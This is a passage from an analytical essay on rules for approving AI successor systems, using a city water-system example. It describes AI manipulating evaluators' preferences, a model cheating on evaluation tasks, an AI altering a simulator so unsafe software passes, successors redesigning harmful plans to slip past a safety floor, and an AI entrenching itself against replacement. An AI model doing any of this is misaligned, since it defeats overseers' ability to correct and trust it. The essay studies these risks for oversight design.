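$B$ is a budget for total influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap on the gap at any one time.

Suppose Bob's original outlook is 0 and the conspiracy theorist's is 1. If Bob would have stayed at 0 without the AI, converting him creates a gap of 1, which a cap of 0.2 forbids. Endorsement alone wouldn't have prevented the conversion, since the later Bob approves of it. But Derek's later self would reject the life of a poet, so the endorsement constraint could protect him even if the change in his preferences was small enough to fall within the cap. These cases somewhat support the defenders' claim that a restriction and an approval test can make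 up for each other's weaknesses.

Neither constraint prevents a small change in preferences that the person later approves of because of that change. The evaluator approves proposal D once the value they place on a point of river health falls from 1 to just below 0.875. Any cap above 0.125 therefore still allows the successor to get D approved, if the city measures the gap in those units.

Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but $\Delta_\theta(t)$ is the whole distance from the baseline at time $t$, so a slow change eventually reaches the cap too. A lasting change also keeps using up the budget at every step. If Diana comes to like exercise and this leaves a permanent gap of 0.1, that gap uses up a budget of 5 after fifty steps, even if the AI has done nothing since the first.

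The formula compares averages, so it can miss a rare but complete conversion. If an AI converts Bob with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves him alone, the average gap is only 0.1. Averaging over many users would hide selective influence in the same way, and the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained did single out a small minority of its users.

Kanwal and Tran propose other constraints that could help with such cases. The AI must not increase a person's expected factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences. This constraint could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's if the theories are false and the trainer's claims about exercise are true. It wouldn't help with an evaluator who has all the facts about D but has come to care less about the river, because it doesn't cover moral disagreement. They also limit conflict among a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments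 and values. When the AI is unsure what someone wants, it should favour policies that keep their options open.

They ran no experiments, and they leave open how to measure preferences, how large the budget should be and which baseline to use. They suggest the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education.

Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's preferences are harmful, as with addiction, discrimination or violence. If a man would go on gambling every night without the AI, helping him stop could create as large a gap from that baseline as getting a non-gambler to start, and the budget would then treat the two alike. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly warns that anchoring people to their current values may keep them from having the kinds of experiences that often change values.

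The city could choose a baseline in which the man gets good treatment, but then it must already have decided that his gambling is a problem to correct. It can't base that decision on the size of the change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues, as Ammann does, that whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about. A later preference may deserve weight if the person formed it carefully, but perhaps not if they had stopped considering all the information they had. To apply this to the gambler, the city would need to know how he came to want to stop, as well as how far his preferences had moved.

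## Whether the two tests fail in different cases

The combined rule did well on the 1,000 invented proposals because the floor stopped two-thirds of the bad changes that the evaluator endorsed and only a fifth of the good tradeoffs. Defenders who say each test catches what the other misses are right only if, for real successors too, bad changes that win endorsement usually breach the floor and good changes seldom do.

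Let $a$ be the share of endorsed bad changes that breach the floor, and $b$ the share of endorsed good tradeoffs that do. The evaluator endorsed 90 bad changes and 300 good tradeoffs, so adding the floor prevents $90a$ wrong admissions and causes $300b$ wrong blocks. If a wrong admission again costs $c$ times as much as a wrong block, the floor is worth adding when

$$90ac > 300b.$$

With $a = 2/3$ and $b = 1/5$, $c$ has to be above 1, as before. If the floor stopped half of each group, $c$ would have to be above 3.3, and with $c$ that high the city would do better to accept only dominating changes.

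There is some reason to expect a high $a$, because the city protects dimensions where losses are grave, and a change that causes such a loss is more likely than most to be bad. But $b$ depends on the predecessor. If the old system spent heavily to score 99 for water safety, many better uses of the money would lower that score a little, so good changes would often breach the floor. If it scored 60, few good changes would need to lower the score. The same list of protected dimensions could therefore work well after one predecessor and badly after another.

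### How many tests a change has to pass

Engineers put several safeguards in a row because a harm that has to get past all of them seldom does. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability

$$0.1^{10} = 0.0000000001,$$

or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability is still 10 per cent, and nine of the safeguards add nothing.

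The combined rule gets only part of this benefit. Suppose that wrong scores hide a loss of water safety with probability 0.1, and that a misleading case persuades the evaluator with probability 0.3. If the two failures are independent, a plan that damages both the drinking water and the river passes both the floor and the evaluator with probability 0.03. Proposal D damages only the river, so its probability of passing stays at 0.3.

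Proposal E also has to pass only one test, but a different one. It gets through whenever the scores hide its loss of water safety, because it then appears to dominate the baseline. Its probability of getting through is therefore 0.1, however careful the evaluator is.

Each added test is also another chance to reject a good change, as it was with Spotify's guardrails. If the scores correctly clear a good tradeoff with probability 0.9, the evaluator approves it with probability 0.9, and the two err independently, it passes both with probability 0.81. Someone guarding against a catastrophe may accept that lower rate, but the city is replacing the predecessor to get good changes.

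### Seven techniques and their shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai examined how far AI alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. They took seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, and reasoned through each pairing. They did not study the combined rule or any other rule for judging a successor's choices.

| Condition | Techniques it may defeat, out of seven | Unclear |
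|---|---|---|
| The AI applies its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations | 6 | 0 |
| The AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| Early in its development, the AI pretends to share people's aims | 4 | 0 |
| Training on one narrow task makes the AI misbehave in many others | 4 | 0 |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| Several AIs collude | 3 | 1 |
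| Developers will not pay the cost of the technique | 2 | 1 |

The three easiest techniques to use are training an AI on human ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger AI. They share nearly all of these weaknesses, so a developer who used all three would have much less protection than one would expect from three techniques.

Other pairs of techniques overlap less in the conditions that defeat them. In AI debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose an AI that is only pretending to share people's aims. Representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns of activity inside a model, may miss that pretence but is less vulnerable to most of the other conditions. According to Dung and Mai, dangerous behaviour in new situations is the only condition that clearly defeats both. They add that nobody yet knows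 whether debate works in practice.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of the entries in their table are open to dispute. One concerns iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs. They list it in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses and that an AI catastrophe is more likely than it would be if the techniques failed separately.

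They also conclude that a technique that fails more often can be the better one to add if it fails under different conditions from the techniques already in use. Likewise, a rough water test that detects what the evaluator would miss may help the city more than a second expert who thinks like the first.

Comparing scores is a very different procedure from asking a judge for a verdict, which gives the defenders some support. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that fixed rules and an AI judge mostly missed different harmful actions, while AI judges tended to miss the same ones. However, nobody in the tests was adapting to the checks.

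### Causes that mislead both tests

Two very different tests can still fail for one reason. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the probability $q_{cc}$ that a common cause defeats two barriers from the probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ that each fails independently when no common cause is at work. The probability that both fail is then

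$$q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2.$$

If the scores fail separately with probability 0.1 and the evaluator with probability 0.3, a common cause that makes both fail 5 per cent of the time raises the probability that both fail from 0.03 to 0.0785. A better evaluator wouldn't help much. If the city halved the evaluator's separate failures to 0.15, the total would fall only to about 0.064, because the common cause alone contributes 0.05.

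The successor is the most obvious common cause of failure in both tests. It runs the pumps and may operate the sensors. If it supplies both the water safety score and the briefing, one false reading distorts the comparison and gives the evaluator a false premise. Even an honest successor could cause this. If it misunderstood how bacteria spread in warm pipes, it would report that the water was safe and recommend the plan that contaminates it.

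Independent measurement would weaken this link, but the city might give that job to another AI, which could make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models that resemble them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises the same concern about software. If one kind of AI writes, defends and tests a program, a flaw that this kind of AI misses can pass all three stages.

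Both tests can also start from the same incomplete brief. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write programs to a single specification, using several models and programming languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed an initial check on a million random inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. They traced many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

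The city's list of dimensions is a specification of this sort. It determines what the city scores and probably shapes what the briefing covers. If nobody thought to list the groundwater beneath the city, the floor doesn't cover it and the evaluator may never hear of it.

Even so, Ron and colleagues found that extra programs helped. When they grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, average failures fell from about 387 for a single program to about 131 for a group. Shared causes reduced but did not remove the benefit of extra programs, and the same could be true of the city's two tests.

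### When a model's conduct affects its score

If a capable AI can out-argue its evaluators, they may also struggle to work out what its scores mean. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had a version of this problem in June 2026 while estimating the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which GPT-6 Astra later replaced. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs for it.

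GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
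| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these measurements robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and estimates above 270 hours are far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably.

A time horizon measures ability rather than safety, but a protected dimension could have the same problem. Suppose a city wanted a successor to be at least as good as GPT-5.6 Sol on a measure like this one. A successor that scored 50 hours without cheating would pass if the baseline were 11.3 hours and fail if it were 71. The city would have to decide how to treat the predecessor's cheating before it could set the floor.

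Once everyone has agreed how to calculate the scores, misleading the judge does not change them, as defenders say. But somebody has to choose the method, and a successor could argue for the one that suits it. METR's standard practice of counting cheating as failure settles this choice in advance. But the rule works only on cheating that METR detects, and METR still didn't trust the result. It instead judged the model's abilities partly from the long-term trend in AI progress and partly from other test results, which the developer had supplied.

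METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect worse behaviour. But it said a future model that showed far less misbehaviour could be more worrying, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A successor's higher honesty score would then be as hard to interpret as GPT-6 Astra's lower number of flags.

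### Pursuing an incomplete list of values

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a machine pursues some of the things a person values and ignores the rest. In the model, the person wants more of each of $L$ attributes of the world, but the machine is given a goal that includes only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.

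They prove that, under certain conditions, the machine will eventually push the person's welfare below any level we name. The proof assumes that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough. The result holds whichever attributes the goal mentions and however the machine pursues it. The machine doesn't have to be hostile to cause this harm, because it has no reason to preserve what its goal leaves out.

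The early stages can look good. In one of their examples, the designers of a content recommender care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these they put in its goal, the recommender eventually leaves them worse off overall than when it started. If they choose revenue and engagement quality, overall value rises at first.

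The forgotten groundwater shows how this could happen under the combined rule. Suppose the successor can raise cost performance by $x$ points by pumping more from the city's wells, that this lowers the groundwater by $x^2/20$ points, and that a point of each is worth the same. The change in value is

$$x - \frac{x^2}{20}.$$

Saving 10 points leaves the city 5 points better off overall, saving 20 makes no overall difference, and saving 40, the most the city's scale allows, leaves it 40 points worse off. But on the dimensions the city scores, each plan raises cost performance and lowers nothing. All three plans therefore dominate the baseline, and the city accepts them without consulting the evaluator.

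The theorem doesn't apply directly to the combined rule, because it concerns a machine that pursues one fixed goal as far as it can, and the rule only accepts or rejects what a successor proposes. The theorem would come close to describing a successor that cared only about acceptance and a few listed scores, but not one that cared about the groundwater.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to prevent this result. The machine can keep every unmentioned attribute constant, so that a gain on its goal is a real gain, but it is hard to hold constant what nobody has thought to mention. Alternatively, the person can revise the goal at regular intervals, choosing the attributes where a little more effort would do the most good. This works as long as the machine doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than the person can respond, or stop the person from intervening. One purpose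 of protecting staff override is to keep that ability to intervene, and in this respect the floor helps the city correct a list it got wrong.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a highly capable AI with a fixed goal that rewards outcomes. They prove that, under their assumptions, the AI causes a catastrophe unless its goal contains a minimum amount of information about what people want. That minimum rises as good outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about.

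In one of their examples, an AI maintains the software for an energy grid, and its goal is to reduce outages and get good results in simulated tests. It reduces outages by relaxing the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid becomes less safe while both measures stay good, so a floor on those measures would not stop the AI.

Marklund and colleagues' main proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. People do generalize, since someone who objects to one poisoned reservoir will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues argue that the difficulty would remain even if the proof allowed for similar outcomes, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work. They also prove that an imperfect goal can improve on the starting point if the AI's capabilities are suitably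 limited, and they suggest updating the goal as the AI acts. The city's evaluator can do something similar by reacting to each new plan.

In other work, the outcome depends on the size of the errors in a measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how pursuing an imperfect measure can become useless, and then harmful, as very large errors become more common relative to very large real gains. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a case in which the measure stays informative however hard someone pursues it. The floor may therefore have another use. If the scores are accurate, it removes the largest mistakes an evaluator could make on the listed dimensions, so approval may remain a useful guide for longer.

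### When the successor adapts to the floor

The calculation with 1,000 proposals assumed that the successor would make the same proposals whatever rule the city used. But if the city rejects E for lowering water safety, the successor may look for a plan like D, which keeps water safety at 90 and finds its savings elsewhere. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained adapted to a filter similarly.

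Repeated attempts also wear down the protection that independent tests provide. If each misleading plan has a 3 per cent chance of passing both tests, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 23 plans passes is

$$1 - 0.97^{23} \approx 0.504.$$

Suppose, then, that the successor redesigns the 60 endorsed bad proposals that breached the floor so that they now meet it, and that the evaluator still endorses them. The 60 good proposals that breached the floor stay as they were. The costs become:

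| | Wrong blocks | Wrong admissions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 340 | 0 | $340$ |
| Endorsement | 40 | 90 | $40 + 90c$ |
| Combined rule | 100 | 90 | $100 + 90c$ |

The combined rule's loss is now 60 higher than that of endorsement alone at every value of $c$, because the floor still blocks 60 good changes but no longer stops any bad change that the evaluator endorses. The city should rely on endorsement if $c$ is below about 3.3 and on dominance if it is higher.

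The successor doesn't have to redesign all 60 for this to happen. If it redesigns a share $f$ of them, the combined rule has the lowest cost of the three only when

$$\frac{1}{1-f} < c < \frac{8}{1+2f}.$$

If the successor redesigns half, $c$ has to be between 2 and 4. Once it redesigns 70 per cent (42 of the 60), no value of $c$ makes the combined rule the best choice. The defenders' reply can therefore hold if the successor adapts somewhat, but not if it reliably designs its harmful plans to avoid breaching the floor.

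Defenders can answer that these totals count mistakes without considering how much harm each one does. The redesigned plans spare water safety and staff override, so they may be far less harmful than the plans they replace. Suppose that each original plan was like E and would have lost 220 weighted points, while each redesigned plan is like D and loses 5. Leaving aside the 40 good proposals that all three rules block, the combined rule now loses

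$$60 \times 60 + 90 \times 5 = 4{,}050$$

weighted points. If the city dropped the floor, the successor would have no reason to redesign anything, and endorsement alone would lose 13,350 points, as it did before. A floor that the successor always gets around can still be worth having if getting around it makes the harm smaller.

This reply is strong when the scores are accurate and the list is complete. A plan that meets the floor can then lose at most 110 points. Even if every redesigned plan lost that much, the combined rule would lose 10,350 points in total, still less than 13,350. Dominance loses 7,200 points, so the combined rule does better than dominance only if the redesigned plans lose fewer than 57.5 points each on average.

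A well-meaning successor could also adapt. It might rework proposal C to keep water safety at 90, giving up a few points of savings. If it did this for all 60 good proposals that breached the floor, the combined rule would wrongly block only 40, the same number as endorsement alone. The effect of adaptation therefore depends on the successor's goals as well as its skill.

A successor could also meet the floor by moving the harm from the drinking water to the groundwater, where neither test would detect it and the limit of 110 points would not apply. If each redesigned plan lost more than 160 points this way, the city would have been better off without the floor.

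## What happens when the rule is applied to successor after successor

A city that replaces its water system once will probably do so again, and each successor it accepts becomes the predecessor of the next. The city then has to decide which system to compare new ones with. It can use a fixed baseline, which stays at the first predecessor's level, or a moving baseline, which resets to the level of each successor it accepts.

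### When gains become obligations

Suppose the city uses a moving baseline, and its first successor raises water safety from 90 to 95 and changes nothing else. The baseline is now (95, 80, 60, 50). The next proposal scores (93, 80, 55, 95), so the change in weighted value is

$$-2 \times 10 - 5 + 45 = +20.$$

This is a good change, but the floor blocks it because 93 is below 95. With a fixed baseline of 90, the change would meet the floor and go to the evaluator. Nobody in the city thought a score of 95 was necessary until the first successor achieved it. Under a moving baseline, a strict floor can only rise, so every gain on a protected dimension becomes a minimum for all later systems.

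An AI could use the floor to avoid replacement. If it put heavy resources into raising water safety to 99, the floor would block any rival that scored 98, even one much better overall. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) mentions a commercial precedent in which manufacturers have sometimes changed their products for little medical benefit, partly because competitors struggle to compare themselves with a changing benchmark.

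A fixed baseline avoids this problem but goes out of date. Suppose that after several successions the city's system scores (95, 80, 85, 85), while the baseline is still (90, 80, 60, 50). A proposal scoring (91, 80, 61, 51) dominates that baseline, so the city accepts it without consulting anyone, even though it scores 98 weighted points lower than the system it replaces.

Conditions can also change. If droughts become more common, the first system, which once scored 90 for water safety, might score only 84 today. Keeping the floor at 90 might rule out every new system, but to lower it to 84, the city would have to estimate the performance of a system it no longer runs.

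### Both baselines in a simulation

Feng and colleagues simulated medical software that its maker keeps updating. The software classifies patients as ill or healthy, and the tests measure how often it is right about each group. An update is acceptable if it is no more than five percentage points worse than a reference model on either measure and better on at least one. The researchers compared several ways of choosing the reference model.

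In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The two measures took turns, so two updates in a row left the model worse on both. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the percentage of ill patients that the final model detected:

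| Reference model | Worsening updates | Updates that improve and worsen |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8 | 69.7 |
| First approved model (fixed baseline) | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| Latest approved model (moving baseline) | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| Every model approved so far | 77.8 | 79.9 |

With worsening updates, the moving baseline gave the worst result, while the fixed baseline limited the decline. The moving baseline gave the best result with mixed updates, where the fixed baseline missed much of the improvement. In that second simulation, the fixed baseline approved about 43 models on average, because almost any model looked acceptable compared with the weak first one.

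Comparing each update with every earlier approved model came close to the best result in both simulations, but was slower to approve large improvements. When each proposed model was four points better than the current one, models under this policy detected an average of 75.3 per cent of ill patients over the whole run, compared with 77.1 per cent under the moving baseline.

These results assume that the patients and the sources of data stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the models change frequently, their safeguards performed badly. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses changing conditions. Feng and colleagues also concede that no fully automatic policy can control errors forever without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of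 years.

### Small losses that add up

The medical software policies allow small losses, whereas the combined rule allows none on protected dimensions. A city that finds this too strict might let each successor lose one point of water safety. After 20 successions with a moving baseline, the score could be

$$90 - 20 \times 1 = 70.$$

With a fixed baseline, safety could never fall below 89. The 20 lost points of safety are worth 200 weighted points, but each comparison would show a loss of at most one point.

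Comparing each successor with every earlier one would also keep safety from falling below 89. But if safety had once reached 95, the minimum would be 94, so the city would still be obliged to keep all but one point of any gain.

If OpenAI compares its next model only with GPT-6.2 Astra, that model's habit of leaving out known obstacles becomes part of the baseline.

Drug researchers have studied this kind of decline, which they call biocreep, for years. When an effective treatment exists for a serious illness, it is usually unethical to give trial patients a placebo, so researchers instead test whether the new drug is worse than the existing one by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, describes how drug B can pass a comparison with drug A, and drug C can pass a comparison with drug B, while small losses between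 A and C go unnoticed. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about heart valves and stents when manufacturers test each generation only against earlier ones.

The margins used in real trials are wide enough to allow this kind of decline. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, collected the margins from 174 trials and used simulations to estimate how likely a treatment that passed was to be worse than the standard. If 69 per cent of the treatments entering such trials were worse than the standard, a treatment that passed the median trial would still have a 56 per cent chance of being worse. This figure depends heavily on the assumed 69 per cent. If only half the treatments entering trials were worse, the average chance after a pass would be 36 per cent.

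A slightly worse treatment may still work well, so Everson-Stewart and Emerson looked at how often a chain of simulated trials ends in approval for a drug that barely works (*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, 2010). Each chain began with an effective drug that had beaten a placebo. Each of the ten drugs that followed had to keep at least half the estimated effect of the current standard.

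When each drug's effect stayed constant, an ineffective drug was approved in at most 6 per cent of chains, and in none under many assumptions. When the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell steadily from 95 to 45 per cent over the chain, an ineffective drug was approved in up to 16.3 per cent of chains and a harmful one in up to 4.9 per cent. In one setting where new drugs also tended to be somewhat weaker than the current standard, an ineffective drug was approved in 23 per cent of chains.

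So biocreep is possible but not inevitable when each comparison tolerates a small loss. Some new drugs were better than the old ones, and the standard often rose and fell instead of steadily declining. Likewise, the city falls to 70 only if every successor uses its full tolerance. That is unlikely if safety scores vary by chance, but if giving up a point of safety saves money, every successor has a reason to do it.

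The chains in which an ineffective drug was approved also tended to begin with an overestimate of the first drug's effect. Researchers calculated each later drug's effect by adding its difference from the standard to the standard's estimated effect, so an early mistake could carry through the chain. A trial can also make two treatments look more alike than they are. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 per cent of participants switch to the other treatment, the probability of wrongly passing a drug can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent. The city would have a similar problem if it tested a successor while the old system was still running some of the pumps.

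*A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo trials, which keeps the baseline partly fixed. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids the chain by comparing several lengths of treatment in one trial. The city could do something similar by keeping a working copy of its first system and running it in simulation beside each new system, to see how the first one copes with today's droughts.

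### Evaluators who change along the way

Neither kind of baseline sets a floor for river health, so a series of endorsed steps can reduce it to nothing. That need not be a mistake, because if the evaluator is well informed and values the river the same way throughout, each approved exchange gains more than it loses by those values, and the city ends up with something the evaluator values more than the river it lost.

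This is no longer true if the evaluator's values change. Suppose each successor proposes to cut river health by five points and offers just enough cost performance to win approval. The first evaluator begins with $r = 1$, valuing a point of river health at one point of cost performance, but before each vote $r$ falls by 5 per cent. Ten successions take river health from 50 to 0, and the total gain in cost performance is

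$$5\,(0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{10}) \approx 38.1.$$

By the original values, the city has lost 50 points of river health to gain 38.1, a net loss of 11.9. By the end, $r$ is about 0.60, so the 50 lost points count as only 29.9 and the same change looks like a gain of 8.2. The evaluator approved all ten steps and now approves the result, but would have refused it as a single proposal at the start.

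This can happen without anyone planning it. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …*, describes how adopting one policy can make the next seem less extreme. Before a country restricts handguns, a total handgun ban is the most extreme option under discussion. After it bans small, cheap handguns, the total handgun ban becomes a middle option between the existing ban and a ban on all firearms. An evaluator who is used to a river at 25 may similarly see 20 as moderate.

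Drift could also speed up. The first evaluators form their values before any successor arrives, but later ones may have grown up with its advice, or the city may ask the current AI to judge its replacement. That AI might favour a successor like itself and so pass on its blind spots. If $r$ fell by 10 per cent at each succession instead of 5, it would be 0.35 after ten successions.

A limit on influence, like the one Kanwal and Tran propose, would help only if the city measured the change from a fixed starting point. If it restarted the measurement with each successor, a 5 per cent shift could pass every time, just as a one-point loss of water safety could.

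### Whether approving each step justifies the whole change

Some people think a very large change can be acceptable if it is gradual and each generation endorses the next. They might object to a machine replacing humanity overnight, but not to their descendants becoming something quite different over thousands of years. Similarly, a woman of sixty may hold values she would have rejected at twenty, and we don't usually think something has gone wrong. On this view, the first evaluator's dislike of the endpoint shouldn't settle whether the change is acceptable, since later evaluators may have learned things the first didn't know.

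The blog post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* gives a good example on the other side. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him 1 per cent more willing to murder. He is comfortable with becoming up to 5 per cent more murderous, so he takes five. The new Gandhi is comfortable with a further 5 per cent, so he takes five more, and continues until he is killing everyone he meets. Each version of Gandhi accepts the next, but the original would be horrified by the last. The post's remedy is for him to fix a limit in advance, while he still wants to keep it.

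If the legitimacy of a change depends on how it came about, as Ammann argues, we can't tell which of these cases the city is in by counting approvals. The pills change Gandhi's values without giving him a reason to change them, so the later Gandhis' approval is no evidence that murder is better than he had thought. The woman of sixty may have changed her mind because of what she saw and did. The last evaluator's approval deserves some weight if each of the city's ten evaluators learned something true about rivers, but if each merely got used to a worse river, ten approvals are hardly better evidence than one.

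Asking the first evaluator about the process would be more useful than asking about the endpoint alone. Parents who send a daughter to university may accept that she could lose their religion there, because they trust her to think for herself. But the first evaluator can give this kind of approval only if somebody explains where the process might lead. If an evaluator would refuse the first step on learning that it leads to the tenth, their vote for the first step doesn't approve the whole change.

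However, a possible bad endpoint isn't always reason enough to refuse the first step. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the 2003 law review article behind the Volokh Conspiracy post, points out that we accept police departments even though in some places they have led to police states. Refusing every first step that carries such a risk would leave us without many institutions we need.

AI succession is also faster than most moral change. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, ten successions would take less than two and a half years, leaving evaluators little time to notice the effects of one before voting on the next. But the first evaluators would probably still be around, and the city could ask them what they thought of the result. Their own values might have drifted by then, so a record of what they said at the start would help.

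### A cycle that neither standard produces

Repeated use of the rule can also cause trouble when the evaluator's values never change. Suppose the city is choosing among three systems with the same protected scores. Two of them drain groundwater, which the city forgot to list but the evaluator knows about. A point of cost performance and a point of river health are each worth one, and the evaluator subtracts the harm to the groundwater:

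| System | Cost performance | River health | Unlisted harm | Evaluator's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| x | 60 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| z | 40 | 80 | 30 | 90 |

The evaluator ranks y first, z second and x last. The city starts with y and uses a moving baseline:

1. The successor proposes x. It dominates y, so the city accepts it without asking the evaluator.
2. The successor proposes z. It doesn't dominate x, but the evaluator prefers it, so the city accepts.
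3. The successor proposes y. It doesn't dominate z, but the evaluator prefers it, so the city accepts and is back where it began.

Neither Pareto dominance nor reflective endorsement can produce this cycle on its own. Under dominance, every accepted change raises the sum of the listed scores, so the city can never return to an earlier system. Endorsement with a stable ranking also prevents a return, because every accepted change moves the city up that ranking. The combined rule allows the cycle because the first step moves the city up one ranking and the next two move it up a different one.

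The city pays for retraining and new equipment in each cycle, and it spends part of each cycle with the system that the evaluator likes least. It can also end up worse off than when it started. If the third proposal scores (49, 50) instead of (50, 50), the evaluator still prefers it to z, by 99 to 90. After three accepted changes, the city then has a system that scores worse than the original on cost and the same on the other measure.

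The floor does make such cycles less common. With a moving baseline and no tolerance, protected scores can never fall, so they must stay equal throughout a cycle. A gain of even one point in water safety at any step would prevent a return to the starting point. A baseline permanently fixed at y also prevents the cycle, but the result may be worse. The city accepts x because it dominates y, then refuses z because the evaluator prefers y to z. The city is then left with x unless it has a procedure for going back.

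Pattanaik and Xu (2008), in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*, prove that any way of comparing options will produce a cycle for some set of options if it meets three conditions: dominance settles a comparison wherever it applies, other features can affect the comparison where it doesn't, and small changes in the scores don't reverse a definite preference.

An example with four water systems illustrates the proof. Systems a and c both score (60, 40) on cost performance and river health, while b and d both score (40, 60). Systems a and d keep a depot open, and b and c close it. The evaluator cares enough about the depot to prefer a to b and d to c. If both of c's scores then rise by one point, to (61, 41), both of d's fall by one, to (39, 59), and the evaluator still prefers d to c, the city can go from a to c by dominance, from c to d by endorsement, from d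 to b by dominance, and from b back to a by endorsement.

Listing everything the evaluator cares about would prevent these cycles, but the city can't be sure it has done so. Another remedy is to require endorsement for every change, including those that dominate the baseline. The rule becomes

$$x_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i \in P, \quad \text{and} \quad E(x) = 1.$$

If the evaluator has a stable ranking and endorses only changes to a higher-ranked system, the city can never return to a system it has left. In the first example, the evaluator would refuse x at the start and the city would keep y. The evaluator could also object to other plans that look better on every listed dimension but damage something the city forgot to list.

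The drawback is that the city can no longer accept an obvious improvement without a vote. The evaluator has to consider every proposal, which takes time, and may wrongly refuse some that are better in every way. In the example with 1,000 proposals, the evaluator endorsed all 60 that dominated the baseline, so the extra requirement would have blocked none of them. If the evaluator had refused 15 of them, the combined rule would have wrongly blocked 115 proposals instead of 100.

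Requiring endorsement for every change also makes it easier for an AI to keep its position. Under the original rule, a rival that dominates the current AI can replace it even if the evaluator objects. If endorsement is always required, the current AI can block even that rival by persuading the evaluator to reject it.

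## Changes to the rule that aim to remove the inherited flaws

Requiring endorsement for every change would stop the city from going round in a circle, but it would also help an AI keep its place. Other changes to the rule have similar drawbacks. The table shows how five of them would treat C, which is good but loses a point of water safety; D, which ruins the river; and E, which gives up thirty points of water safety. As before, the evaluators endorse all three, unless the change to the rule gives the city different evaluators or better information.

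| Change to the rule | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reject (wrong) | Accept (wrong) | Reject |
| Tolerate a loss of one protected point | Accept | Accept (wrong) | Reject |
| Demand 20 unprotected points per protected point lost | Accept | Accept (wrong) | Reject |
| Demand a supermajority for any breach of the floor | Accept | Accept (wrong) | Depends on how many members the successor misleads |
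| Use evaluators the successor has not influenced | Reject (wrong) | Reject | Reject |
| Have outsiders measure every dimension | Reject (wrong) | Reject if false figures won the approval | Reject |

No single change can both unblock C and stop D, so the city needs at least two. A one-point tolerance together with uninfluenced evaluators would give the right verdict on all five original proposals, if the city could find such evaluators.

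### Allowing small losses

With a tolerance of $t_i$ on each protected dimension, the floor becomes

$$x_i \ge b_i - t_i \text{ for every } i \in P.$$

If the city allows a loss of one point of water safety, C goes to the evaluator, who approves it. E still fails by 29 points.

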